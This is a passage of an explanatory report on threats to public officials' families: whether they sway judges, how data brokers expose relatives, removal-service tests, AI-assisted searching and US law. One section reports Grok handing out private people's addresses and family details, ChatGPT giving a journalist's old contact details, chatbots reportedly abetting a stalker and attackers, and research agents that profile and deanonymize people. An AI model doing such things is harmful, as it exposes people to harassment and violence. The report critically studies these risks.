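Neither study had a comparison group, so nobody can say how these judges would have ruled without the threats. The judges' public record gives some support to what they said. Inkstick reports that more than 850 lawsuits have challenged the Trump administration's policies, and that judges have at least partly blocked the government in over 150 of them. Judge Boasberg found probable cause for contempt a few weeks after activists began attacking his daughter. Intimidation has not stopped judges from ruling against the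 government, but it might have prevented some rulings, and the total doesn't show how many there would otherwise have been.

Researchers could run a better test because federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random. They could compare judges' decisions before and after a threat with those of colleagues who hear similar cases and receive no threats. They would need the Marshals' records of who received threats and when. They would also have to account for existing differences between threatened judges and the others, since threats tend to follow particular kinds of ruling.

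### A stronger study from Italy

*Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that higher pay for town executives in Italy led to significantly more criminal attacks on the politicians who received it. The study covers attacks on politicians rather than threats to their families. It used a regression discontinuity, comparing towns just above and just below a fixed cutoff where executive pay jumps. These towns should otherwise be much alike, so a sharp difference in attacks between them is probably due to pay.

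The study's proposed explanation is that better-paid politicians were less willing to do favours for criminals and more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, an important source of money for organised crime. Criminal groups then moved from bribery to violence, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

This fits a fuller version of the *Plata o Plomo?* model, in which officials who are caught taking bribes lose their salaries. A higher salary gives an official more to lose by granting a corrupt favour, so the group has to press harder to get it. The Italian results give less support to the prediction that better pay attracts better candidates. The published version of the study attributes the effects to changes in how sitting politicians behaved, with no improvement in who held office. Pulejo and Querubín also found that the effects faded after three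 years.

The study is strong evidence that standing up to criminals can provoke attacks, but it does not directly measure whether the attacks worked. The better-paid politicians still resisted corruption more overall, so the violence cannot have cancelled out the effect of the extra pay, at least at first. That effect later faded, possibly because the attacks wore politicians down or because they got used to the higher pay.

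No study with a comparably strong design appears to have tested whether threats to relatives change what judges, politicians or journalists decide. The 2025 survey of women journalists described earlier comes closest for journalists, because some respondents admitted censoring their own work. They were much more candid than the judges, perhaps because a journalist can drop a story without breaking an oath. But the survey was not specific to threats against relatives, and it had no comparison group.

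### What families pay, and who takes the job

Threats can do lasting damage even if they don't change a ruling. One federal judge who heard an immigration case received more than 700 threatening phone calls, and somebody posted the floor plan of the judge's home online. The judge spent a substantial amount of personal money on a safe room and other defences. Waldman (2026) writes in *Protecting Those Who Protect the Constitution* that the family practised what to do if someone broke in, and that the judge had to vary departure times and routes. The judge also warned the child's school, which had to hold more training for a possible shooting, so the threats affected other people's children too.

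Other judges told the Brennan Center that they had paid for private security or restricted their children's routines. Some worried that they might owe income tax on any extra protection the government gave them. The Brennan Center wants Congress to make clear that this protection is not taxable.

A judge can end most of these burdens by resigning, and some of those interviewed had considered it. None of the published accounts gives a number or identifies anyone who left mainly because of threats to relatives. The Federal Bar Association warns in its *FBA CHD 2026 Talking Points and FAQs* (2026) that the courts cannot sustain the loss of judges who leave because "they and their families are not safe". But the document was written to lobby for funding, and it gives no figures to support the warning.

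Federal judges serve for life, so threats may affect prospective judges more than sitting ones. Janine Geske, who sat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court from 1993 to 1998, received death threats and had to move her family during her career. In the ABA Journal's *Retired judges warn that the rule of law is unraveling*, she said that many former colleagues who would have made wonderful judges now tell her "it's not worth it". *Plata o Plomo?* predicts this effect, but her account is one person's report of private conversations, and those colleagues may also have been thinking of the pay, the workload or the confirmation process.

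Threats would deter some candidates more than others. In the formula, people with young children or close families have more to lose, so they might be the first to decline, whatever their ability. Female judges and judges of colour told the Brennan Center about especially severe threats tied to their identities. If such threats discourage people like them from applying, the bench could also become less representative.

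Figures on threats and resignations don't include people who never apply to be judges. But many states have commissions that take applications for judgeships, and their files could show whether, after an attack on a judge, fewer experienced lawyers apply in that state than in neighbouring states. That comparison would be more convincing than further interviews with people who accepted the job.

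## How public records and data brokers expose relatives

A threat is more frightening when the sender has the family's address. In the United States, a stranger can often find it on a people-search site for free or for a few dollars. Many of these addresses come from public records of home purchases, marriages and court cases. Data brokers collect the records, match them to names and sell the resulting profiles, which usually list relatives.

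### From a paper record to a listing

The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered nine data brokers to explain their business and described what it learned in *Data Brokers* (2014). None of the nine collected information directly from the people it concerned. They used three classes of source:

- government records, such as property deeds, court files, marriage records and professional licences
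- other public material, such as phone directories, news reports and open social media profiles
- commercial data, such as shops' customer lists and magazine subscriptions

Suppose a judge's sister buys a house, and the county files a deed with her name and address. A data broker might get the record through an automatic feed or buy it from a smaller company that sends people to local offices to collect records. If the deed exists only on paper, someone scans it or types it in.

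When a data broker finds a woman's name in a home sale record, it has to work out which person of that name bought the house. It compares details such as her age and earlier addresses, then adds the house to the file that seems to match. That file may already contain her phone number from a directory and her job from a social media profile. Combining details that reveal little on their own shows who she is and where she lives.

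Finally, the broker sells the profile or shows it online. The FTC found that companies selling people-search products did little to screen buyers and did not establish why they wanted the information.

Some records have legal limits on their use, and in 2014 at least 22 states restricted the commercial use of voter records. But one of the nine brokers got contact details from 20 sources, so closing one source may not hide an address. Seven of the nine also bought or sold data among themselves, which makes it almost impossible for the sister to trace where a listing began.

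In *What to Expect When You're Accessing* (Take, Young and colleagues, 2024), four researchers looked themselves up on 20 popular people-search sites. Some sites charged for a full report, while others showed addresses for free and advertised the paid sites, often for a commission. Even the paid sites commonly displayed the names of related people before payment.

### How a site decides who is related

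Listings often say "possible relatives" because the broker has inferred the relationship. *'Clif Notes' on Interpreting Seneca Searches*, a Children's Wisconsin guide to one kind of search report, describes a simple version of the method. The closest category covers anyone who has shared both an address and a surname with the person in the last 20 years or so, which the guide says "tends to be immediate family".

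Matching relatives by surname and address works well for a son who grew up in the house under the family name. It would miss a wife who kept her own surname and could include a former wife who kept her husband's. Two unrelated people called Garcia might also match if they rented flats in the same building and the records left out the flat numbers.

Lists of "associates" are even looser. They generally include roommates, partners, landlords and tenants, according to The Outline's *How that creepy fake genealogy site knows so much about you*. Take and colleagues bought reports on themselves and found that the long lists of possible relatives and neighbours were often only partly correct. They could not tell how the sites had produced these lists.

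These errors give a family little protection. Someone with a partly correct list can still reach the judge's real daughter, and may also threaten a former tenant who has never met the judge.

The errors probably don't affect everyone equally. *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski, 2022) examined one large broker's marketing data on adults in North Carolina. Younger people, ethnic minorities and people in poorer areas were less likely to appear in it, and when they did appear, their data was more likely to be wrong. If people-search listings follow the same pattern, families in these groups are harder to find but may be more likely to get a visit meant for someone else.

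### Interdependent privacy

One person's privacy often depends on what other people disclose. Researchers call this interdependent privacy. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models protect personal information, applies the term to contact lists, location data and DNA. Sharing a phone's contact list, for example, exposes everyone in it.

DNA is perhaps the clearest case of one person's data exposing relatives. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that researchers searched a genealogy company's database for distant relatives of 1.28 million people in it, and found a likely match about 60% of the time. Someone who uploads their DNA data therefore helps identify cousins who never agreed to it.

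Relatives can also expose a public figure's home address. A judge might remove every listing in her own name and post nothing online, but her husband's listing would still give the address of the house they share, and her mother might post a photo of a birthday party on its front lawn. The FTC described this problem in brokers' marketing databases, where details about someone who had opted out could still appear in a spouse's record.

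A public figure can expose even a relative who is careful about privacy. A judge's official biography, or a speech thanking her family, might name a daughter who has stayed off social media. Strangers can then look up the daughter's name on a people-search site, which may list her home address.

People who try to remove their listings from people-search sites often have their families in mind. *It Feels Like Whack-a-mole* (Take et al., 2022) reports interviews with 18 people who had sought removal for themselves or, in one case, a friend. Six worried that the sites linked them to family members. One was comfortable with some online presence but did not want a stranger to "send my mom a threatening letter".

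People may be less careful with someone else's personal information than with their own. *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017) cites earlier research which found that people value their own information significantly more than their friends'. The gap may be smaller when the information belongs to a parent or child. *IDP-Bench* cites a study in which people disclosed less about others when they were more aware of the consequences, so talking to the family about those consequences might help at no cost.

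Official protection mostly overlooks these links, since few judges' relatives have enrolled in the federal judiciary's programme for reducing personal information online.

Ron Zayas, who runs a company that sells privacy protection to judges, argues in Judicature's *Staying Safe* (2025) that people with adequate online protection should not receive pizzas they didn't order. His claim is too strong, and it suits his business. Whoever sent the pizzas could have found a judge's house through a spouse's listing or a property record. Removing Judge Lasnik's own details would not have hidden the homes of his two adult children.

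### Tests of opt-outs and removal services

A person can opt out of a people-search site by asking the company to stop showing their profile. Each site has its own procedure, and some require an identity document or a phone number first. Removal services send these requests for a fee.

Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* (2024) describes a test of seven data-removal services on 13 people-search sites. The researchers found 332 profiles of 28 volunteers, signed the volunteers up for the services and checked the sites again over four months. The services removed 117 profiles, or 35%. The best removed 68% and the worst 4%. Price was a poor guide to effectiveness, since a service costing $20 a year removed 65% and one costing $120 removed 4%.

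The researchers also sent manual opt-out requests for four more volunteers, which removed 33 of 47 profiles (70%). Optery, which sells the service that removed 68%, objected that trained privacy specialists had made these requests, so the result does not show what ordinary people would achieve. The objection is fair, even though Optery has an obvious interest. Four volunteers are also too few to show that manual requests beat the best services. Consumer Reports has a stake too, because it runs an opt-out service, described in its *Reflections on Two Years of Operating an Authorized Agent Service*.

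In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, He, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had 71 people subscribe for a month to four services that remove personally identifiable information (PII). On average, the services removed 48.2% of the records they found for each person, from 23.4% for the worst service to 76.6% for the best.

This average may be too high because the researchers relied on the services' own status reports and had to count "removed" and "not found" together. One researcher subscribed to all four services, though, and confirmed that the removals they reported were real. Consumer Reports checked the people-search sites directly, so its 35% is the stricter measure. Neither group of volunteers resembled judges' families. More than three quarters of those in the 2025 study were students, who tend to have fewer property and court records.

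He and colleagues also asked participants whether the records were about them. The 25 who answered recognised only 41.1% as their own, said 30.7% were about someone else, and were unsure about the rest. A customer could therefore see a long list of successful removals while the listing with their real address stayed up.

Signing up for a removal service can also compromise relatives' privacy. He and colleagues examined the sign-up forms of ten services and found that one required customers to name relatives and three more invited them to. These details help the service find the right listings, but they also tell another company who the customer's relatives are.

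### Why some listings almost always remain

If a public figure has six relatives, each with 20 listings, the family has 120 listings to remove. Twenty per person is a reasonable assumption for the whole industry, since Consumer Reports found about 12 profiles per person on only 13 sites.

Now suppose each request succeeds with probability 0.95, far better than any service in either test, and that each outcome is independent of the others. The average number of listings left is

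120 × 0.05 = 6

and the chance that none is left is

0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2%.

A single relative with 20 listings would have a 36% chance of removing them all. To give the whole family an even chance, each request would have to succeed about 99.4% of the time. The rates from the tests leave many more listings:

| Removal rate | Where the rate comes from | Average left out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
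| 95% | Assumed for the example | 6 |
| 70% | Opt-outs by hand, Consumer Reports | 36 |
| 48.2% | Four services, He and colleagues | 62 |
| 35% | Seven services, Consumer Reports | 78 |

In practice, removals are not independent. Take and colleagues found that four groups were behind 14 of the 20 sites they studied, and that removing a profile from one site usually removed it from the others in its group, so they needed only ten requests to cover all 20 sites. If the family's listings followed this pattern, their removal would depend on 60 separate outcomes instead of 120. An average of six listings would still remain, but the chance of removing them all would rise to about 5% (0.95⁶⁰).

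Companies that resist removal requests make it less likely that a relative can get every listing removed. In the Consumer Reports test, one site removed 66% of profiles and another only 16%. If 19 of the 20 sites always comply and one never does, the success rate is still 95%, but each relative keeps one listing.

The count also doesn't reflect how dangerous each listing is. Six listings with a student's old address may do no harm, while one with a daughter's current address could be enough for someone to reach her.

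#### Listings that come back

Removed listings can return because brokers keep collecting new data. The three people-search companies in the FTC's study did not offer to delete information, saying this would be futile because the same details would reappear when they next refreshed their databases. Two of them let people hide a profile instead. A company that hides a profile but keeps the data can recognise a new record about the same person and hide that too, so complete deletion may make a new listing more likely than hiding does.

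It is unclear how quickly listings return. The people interviewed in 2022 described removal as never-ending, but the researchers who removed their own profiles for the 2024 study saw none reappear after two months. Consumer Reports did not recheck profiles once they had gone. In an online discussion of the test, one of its researchers said that profiles do multiply again, but that most had stayed down during the period the team studied.

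Even if removed listings reappeared slowly, they would add up over a judge's career. At a hypothetical rate of 2% a month, about 25 of the family's 114 removed listings would be back online after a year unless someone kept sending removal requests.

### Should anyone be able to look up an address?

Brokers argue that the information they republish is already public. When a California researcher working with Take and colleagues asked one site for their own data, the company replied that the data was "publicly available information" and therefore exempt from state privacy laws. Governments have good reasons to open property and court records. Buyers need to know who owns a house, and reporters use the same records to check whether a judge has a financial interest in a case.

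Listings also have practical uses. Lawyers need addresses to serve court papers, and the FTC found that customers for people-search products included lawyers, investigators and people tracing old friends. Child-welfare workers can use similar searches to find relatives of a child who needs a home.

Landlords' need to check tenants is a weaker reason for keeping people-search listings public. Federal law regulates reports used to decide who gets housing, credit or a job, and people-search companies generally told the FTC's investigators that their terms forbid these uses. A landlord can get a regulated report without the tenant's address and relatives' names being public.

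Privacy advocates reply that copying a record can make it more dangerous. In *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the privacy group EPIC about chatbots that pass on brokers' data, Sherman (2026) compares a broker's listing with a paper file in a government office. To see the file, a stranger has to know roughly where the person lives, go there, request the record and perhaps wait. A stranger can use the listing from anywhere in the country with little more than a name.

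Having to travel to a county office for records would not stop someone as persistent as Den Hollander, but it would deter many people who are angry about a ruling. Boelter's list of people-search sites suggests that even a determined attacker may prefer to search online.

Sherman's comparison is less convincing where local governments have put their own records online, since the original stays online even after a broker removes its copy. Even there, the broker adds a list of the owner's possible relatives and where to find them, which a property record usually lacks.

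Many useful searches would still be possible if brokers restricted access. A broker could ask lawyers and child-welfare agencies to prove who they are and why they need an address. For reunions, it could forward a message and let the recipient decide whether to answer. This would cost more than selling a profile to anyone with a credit card, and a patient liar might still get an address. But a judge's sister would no longer have to rely on 20 companies honouring her opt-out request.

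## What chatbots and AI agents add to the search

Someone looking for a judge's sister can now ask a chatbot for her address instead of working through 20 people-search sites. They can also use an AI agent, a language model that searches, reads pages and decides its next step by itself over many steps. Either tool could help in four ways:

- It can retrieve an address that some website already lists.
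- It can link facts about one person that are scattered over unconnected pages.
- It can infer something that no page states, such as where a person spends the weekend.
- It can do all this for many people at little cost.

The most direct evidence on retrieval is a news site's test of one chatbot, and the rest comes from two 2026 research papers. None of the three was designed to measure how well AI finds a public figure's family.

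### The Grok test

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on the web and on Musk's social network, X. In December 2025 the technology news site Futurism gave the free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok immediately gave the correct current home address for ten of them. Seven answers contained a former home address, and four contained a correct workplace.

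Grok gave details of the wrong people in a dozen cases, often listing several people with similar names and an address for each. It refused outright only once. These counts add up to 34, so either at least one answer belongs to two groups or "a dozen" is approximate.

Grok often added information the reporters had not asked for, including phone numbers, email addresses and accurate lists of family members with their addresses. One answer named several of a person's children. Someone who asked only about a judge could therefore get the address of an adult daughter they had never heard of. People-search sites also show possible relatives, but the visitor often has to look up each one separately.

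Ten out of 33 is 30%, but even if the names were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 47%. Dupré does not explain how the reporters chose the names, and they presumably needed people whose addresses they could check. The test is still more relevant to families than a test on celebrities would be, because most relatives are private individuals, like the people in the test.

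ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests, citing privacy. A chatbot with web search can refuse to give out addresses, so Grok's answers reflected how xAI had built and tested it. Sherman notes that Grok cited a data broker as the source of at least some of the addresses, so in those cases it was passing on an existing listing. But Dupré writes that Grok also compared listings with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records.

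Grok's wrong answers may also be harder to recognise than a data broker's. A people-search site lists namesakes and leaves the visitor to choose between them, so the uncertainty is obvious. Dupré found that Grok presented its findings with "authoritative ease", so an angry person might not wonder whether the address belonged to somebody else.

### Whether Grok still gives out addresses

xAI did not reply to Futurism, and it does not appear to have announced a change since. (The company's name has changed: Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, calls Grok's maker SpaceXSI.) Nor does anyone appear to have published a repeat of the address test. The little evidence from 2026 is mixed.

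In February, Grok reportedly published an adult performer's legal name and birthdate without being asked for them. The performer said she had worked to keep both private. Accounts impersonating her then appeared, and people reposted stolen content under her legal name, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*. The entry relies on a single report. If that report is right, Grok was still giving out personal details unprompted two months after the Futurism test. Revealing a performer's legal name may also expose her parents and siblings, who often share the surname.

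In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, the journalist Novak (2026) describes asking five chatbots for his own phone number in May. Grok refused, even after he repeatedly claimed that it was a matter of life or death. If Grok still declined only one request in 33, there was only about a 3% chance that it would refuse on the one name he tried, which suggests that its behaviour had changed. But Novak asked Grok for a phone number, not an address, and Grok recognised that he was asking about himself, so it could respond quite differently to a request for a stranger's home address.

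ChatGPT did worse than Grok in this test. It gave Novak's old phone number and, when he asked, an old home address. Both apparently came from a freedom-of-information request he sent to a US government agency in 2016, which was still online as a PDF. Opting out of every people-search site would not have removed that document. Someone using a search engine might also have found the details, but only if they thought to open and read an obscure file.

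Novak also recounts a case that Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review, in which an Israeli software developer began getting customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) says Guo's article covered ongoing research on how people can use chatbots to find personal information. A systematic study could settle questions that a handful of journalists' trials cannot, if the researchers repeat it as companies update their products.

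### What an agent learned from a name and an employer

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that shows people how much a stranger could find out about them. They tested it on 30 volunteers, all first authors at a recent computer science conference. The agent started with only each person's full name and main affiliation. Three computer science doctoral students did the same task by hand, and human reviewers checked the agent's findings.

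| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 |
| GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 |
| Doctoral students | 15.4 | 100% | 18 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of these models, the agent found about 89 true facts and 7 false ones for each person. The students found about 15 facts and made no mistakes. The paper calls them human experts, but they were not professional investigators, who might have found more.

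In their summary, Chen and colleagues report over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. No single row of the table quite matches all three figures, though people are likely to quote them together. The version that found 96 facts took 21 minutes, slightly longer than the students, while the version that finished in 5 minutes found 70. The cost is plausible, because the Gemini version used about 565,000 tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies charge for) per person, which would total $2.83 even if all of them were charged at the $5 per million that the researchers give for the model's output.

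The agent found about six times as much as the students did in a similar time, without a person having to do the searching.

When the researchers switched off web search, the chatbots got almost nothing right. The facts therefore came from live web pages, not from the models' memory, so taking a page down can still help. Removal may not be enough, because archives and mirror sites often keep copies.

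#### Three tiers of information

Chen and colleagues sort personal information by how much reasoning it takes to uncover. The first tier is information that appears explicitly on a page, such as an email address, which an ordinary search engine can find.

The second tier is information that a single source implies but doesn't state. Their example is a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can work out the blogger's city and approximate age.

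Information in the third tier can be found only by combining sources. Suppose a judge mentions in a speech that her son rows, and a college website lists a rower with her surname. Someone who sees both can make a good guess that the rower is her son, even though this isn't stated in either source.

In a separate survey, 60 people rated the third tier as more invasive than the second, and the second as more invasive than the first. They disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invades someone's privacy at all. Many people apparently don't object to anyone reading the judge's speech or the college website, but would object to what a stranger could conclude from both.

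In one of the paper's case studies, the agent used a volunteer's public posts about cafes, restaurants and weekends to work out a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of income. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked, since none of it appeared on any one page. This is good evidence that an agent can locate relatives whom nobody has listed, but it is one case, and the researchers presumably chose it because it was striking.

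#### Whether the study measured family ties

The study's closest category to family, "interpersonal relationships", also includes friends and professional contacts. Across the four models the researchers tried in the agent, 94% of the facts in this category were correct, and 98% were correct with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures are weak evidence about spouses and children. The subjects were academics whose papers list their co-authors, so colleagues may make up much of the category. The percentages also cover only the facts the agent reported, so an agent that correctly named one co-author and missed three siblings would score 100%.

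The 60 people in the survey rated each category's sensitivity on a seven-point scale. They gave relationships 6.5 and location, which includes home addresses, 6.9. They gave publications and awards, which made up much of what the agent found, only 3.1. A count of 96 facts therefore sounds more alarming than it is, because a long publication list can supply dozens of them.

#### How far the results apply to other people

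Academics have unusually large public records, and Chen and colleagues describe their sample as a worst case. An agent would probably find much less about a judge's brother who drives a lorry. But the models date from 2025 and newer ones are more capable, so the figures may understate what an agent could find now.

A second study partly answers the objection about academics. The researchers ran the agent, using GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Three quarters of the volunteers found information that somebody had published without their consent, and all of them said they had no control over it.

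Other people had published much of the material about the academics too, often on university websites. A student in China complained online that university publicity articles give students' full names, classes and photos, and that anyone can find them with a name and a region. The post received more than 13,000 likes. A university that announces a prize for a judge's daughter exposes her in the same way, and an opt-out request to a data broker doesn't remove the announcement.

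### Linking anonymous accounts to names

A judge's son might post under a nickname so that nobody connects him with his parent. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can identify the person behind such an account.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to unmask anonymous users of these sites. Instead, they selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network. They removed the names, links and usernames from a summary of each account and gave the summary to an AI agent with web access. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest.

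Researchers describe such results with two measures. Precision is the share of the answers that are right, and recall is the share of all the people in the test whom the agent identified:

precision = 226 / (226 + 25) ≈ 90%

recall = 226 / 338 ≈ 67%

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent did less well on two smaller sets of Reddit users, with a recall of 25% to 52%. It also correctly identified at least 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work. Those interviews were truly anonymous, so the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and cannot be certain of them.

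The test summaries did not contain the users' names but could contain the names of people connected with them. A daughter who never posts her surname may still reveal who she is by mentioning her brother.

#### Searching a large pool

Lermen and colleagues also built a system that compares profiles in bulk. They gave it 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it search for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they set it to answer only above a confidence threshold at which 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method that did not use language models found 0.1% at the same precision.

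The share of accounts the system found fell only modestly as the pool grew. At 90% precision, it was 68% in a pool of 1,000 and 55% in the full pool of 89,000.

How much people had written mattered much more. In another test, the researchers split the Reddit activity of nearly 10,000 film fans into two profiles each and tried to match the halves using only opinions about films. At 99% precision, the system matched 2.8% of the users. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of those who had discussed a single film in both halves, and 48% of those who had discussed at least ten.

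These results have two biases, which the researchers acknowledge. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, so they are easier to identify than most anonymous users. Every person in the main tests also had a matching account in the pool, whereas someone searching for a judge's son would not know whether the son had one.

The second bias matters because precision falls when few of the people searched for have an account in the pool. At 99% precision, the system found about 445 of the 987 accounts and made four or five mistakes. If someone used it to search for 1,000 people, only 100 of whom had an account in the pool, a rough calculation at the same rates gives 45 accounts found and about five mistakes, so precision would fall to about 90%. It could fall further, because any match for the other 900 people would be wrong.

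### Faces and photographs

In November 2025 Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a photo of his vandalised front lawn on X. Another user asked Grok where it was, and Grok replied publicly with an exact street address. Wilkins reports in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that the reply had more than 1.3 million views and was still online at the time of writing. Street-level images of the address seemed to show the same yard.

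Grok could have found the address by searching for Portnoy's name, which is a simpler explanation than identifying the house from its garden. Portnoy had posted the photo under his own name and said that it showed his home, and a newspaper had already reported which town he had bought a mansion in. Grok also described the mailbox as a manatee, while Wilkins saw a walrus, so it may not have examined the picture closely. The incident is better evidence of retrieval than of skill at locating photos. It exposed both Portnoy and anyone who lived with him.

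The data attached to photos can also reveal a location. In one set of tests, Chen and colleagues' agent collected 49 images, of which only seven still had attached data about things like the camera, the creator or, in some cases, the place.

Face search finds a name from a picture, so it could identify a relative who appears without a caption in a public figure's family photo. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 newspaper report about modified camera glasses that could reveal strangers' personal details within seconds of the wearer looking at them. A demonstration like this shows that the method works on some people, but not how often it fails or identifies the wrong person.

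Their own agent had the easier task of finding a photo of someone whose name it already had. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found a genuine photo of the right person 83% of the time, compared with 40% for the students. A recent photo may be as useful as an address to someone planning to approach a relative in public.

### Documented misuse, cloned voices and fake images

Several documented cases of violence or stalking have involved chatbots. Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, mentions a case in which the US Justice Department alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a violent stalker. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, describes a man who used ChatGPT to research explosives before blowing up a vehicle in Las Vegas in January 2025. It also describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining an attack plan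 with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates.

None of these cases involves a public figure's relative, so they show that some violent people use chatbots, but not that anyone has used one to find a judge's daughter. It is also unclear whether whoever sent pizzas to Judge Lasnik's adult children used AI, a people-search site or something else. Police can answer such questions when they obtain chat logs, and in the Las Vegas case records of the man's conversations became part of the investigation.

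AI could also make the threat more convincing by letting a caller make a kidnapper's demand without having kidnapped anyone. If a journalist answered the phone and heard a copy of his daughter's voice begging for help, his estimate of p, the chance in the earlier formula that the danger is real, would jump to nearly 1.

The effect of a cloned voice would probably not last, because the journalist can call his daughter. It is therefore more useful for getting money within the hour than for influencing a court ruling next month. The call might still badly frighten a family, which is enough for a caller who only wants to punish a public figure.

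Fake images are harder to undo. Dupré reports that stalkers have used AI to create violent content to harass their victims. A fake picture of a judge's son committing a crime would work like the false accusations against Judge Boasberg's daughter, and the audience, unlike the family, would not immediately know it was fake.

### Do search engines and data brokers already suffice?

Dupré acknowledges the argument that Grok only searches existing databases. Sherman accepts that a violent person could find a people-search site with an ordinary search engine, and holds the brokers responsible for selling the addresses.

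The history of attacks supports this argument up to a point. Three of the five attacks at officials' homes described earlier happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Boelter, in Minnesota, had a list of people-search sites. People who spend weeks preparing to kill someone can find a listed address without AI, so using it would save them very little effort.

A chatbot could matter more to someone who is angry for one evening. It saves that person from sorting through crowded listings and advertisements, and sometimes from paying a fee, and it may supply relatives' addresses without being asked. Such people are more likely to send a pizza or a threatening letter than to turn up with a gun. If free retrieval has any effect, it will probably increase the number of frightening deliveries and messages that families receive.

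#### Where AI improves on a data broker

AI adds more when no site lists the relative correctly. An agent that reads a wedding announcement or a speech could find a married daughter whom a data broker missed because it matches relatives by surname. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy research, explains that building profiles from such scattered material used to take a lot of expertise, and that researchers considered it too expensive on a large scale. Language models have since made it feasible.

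Lermen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about anonymous accounts. A skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their system used, so the main change is the lower cost. A trained investigator like Den Hollander would gain less from this than someone with the same grievance and no idea how to look.

In 2025, people without technical skills could not yet get the full benefit of these tools. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o used as an ordinary chatbot found nine facts per person, fewer than the students found. Only the agent the researchers had built themselves found 70 or more. This gap has probably narrowed, because Lermen and colleagues got their results on individual accounts by giving existing agents a description of the person.

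Neither paper measured how much AI helps an ordinary person. Chen and colleagues compared an agent with students, but it would be more useful to compare people who have a chatbot with people who have only a search engine. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to these two groups and ask them to find the relatives of people who had consented and whose families had also consented. If both groups did equally well, the argument that brokers already suffice would be much stronger.

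#### Who gains from cheap searches

Time and money matter most to someone with a long list of targets. At the students' rate of 18 minutes per person, profiling 1,000 people would take about 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks. An agent could do it for $3,000, at $3 per person, and several copies could run at the same time. About 7% of the facts would be wrong, but a sender who wants to frighten as many families as possible may not care. If whoever sent the pizzas to judges and their relatives found the addresses by hand, the search must have been a large part of the work.

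Chatbots built into social networks also let people profile others without building an agent. Chen and colleagues submitted usernames to the AI features of 11 large platforms and asked for profiles. Eight answered directly, one answered indirectly, and Reddit and WeChat declined.

Governments that punish exiles' relatives can already find out where those relatives live, but they may not know who is behind a critic's pseudonym, and so cannot tell whose parents to question. A tool that identifies even a quarter of such critics for a few dollars each would put at risk families who had been safe only because officials didn't know they were related to a critic.

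## Criminal laws against threatening an official's family

In the United States, two sections of the federal criminal code specifically protect officials' relatives. 18 U.S.C. § 115 punishes attacks and threats against them, and § 119 punishes publishing a home address or similar details in order to frighten someone or help others hurt them. Finding out where a judge's daughter lives, through a chatbot or county records, is not usually a crime. Criminal law mostly applies to what the searcher does afterward.

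### Threats and attacks: § 115

Congress passed § 115 in 1984. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, reproduces the text in TRAC's *Influencing, impeding, or retaliating against a Federal official*. To convict someone of an offence against a relative, prosecutors have to prove four things:

- **The official is federal.** The law covers the president and vice president, members of Congress, cabinet secretaries, the CIA director, federal judges and law enforcement officers, and other federal employees whom a separate murder law (§ 1114) protects. It also covers people who used to hold these posts, if the motive is retaliation for their work.
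- **The victim is immediate family.** This means a spouse, parent, brother, sister or child, someone the official is raising as a parent would, or any other relative by blood or marriage who lives in the official's home.
- **The defendant committed one of the listed acts.** These are assault, kidnapping and murder, attempts or conspiracies to kidnap or murder, and threats to assault, kidnap or murder.
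- **The defendant had the official's work in mind.** The aim must be to impede, intimidate or interfere with the official on duty, or to retaliate for something the official did on duty.

Justice Barrett's sister in South Carolina counts as immediate family under this definition. A judge's grandchild or son-in-law counts only if they live with the judge, and an unmarried partner does not count even if they do.

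Section 115 covers threats against a judge's family whether they are meant to punish the last ruling or influence the next one, so prosecutors don't have to decide which the sender intended. Someone who threatens a judge's son over a gambling debt has not broken this law, because the threat has nothing to do with the judge's work.

| Offence against a relative | Longest prison term |
|---|---|
| Threatening to assault | 6 years |
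| Threatening to kidnap or murder | 10 years |
| Simple assault | 1 year |
| Assault with physical contact, or with intent to commit another felony | 10 years |
| Assault causing bodily injury | 20 years |
| Assault causing serious bodily injury, or with a dangerous weapon | 30 years |
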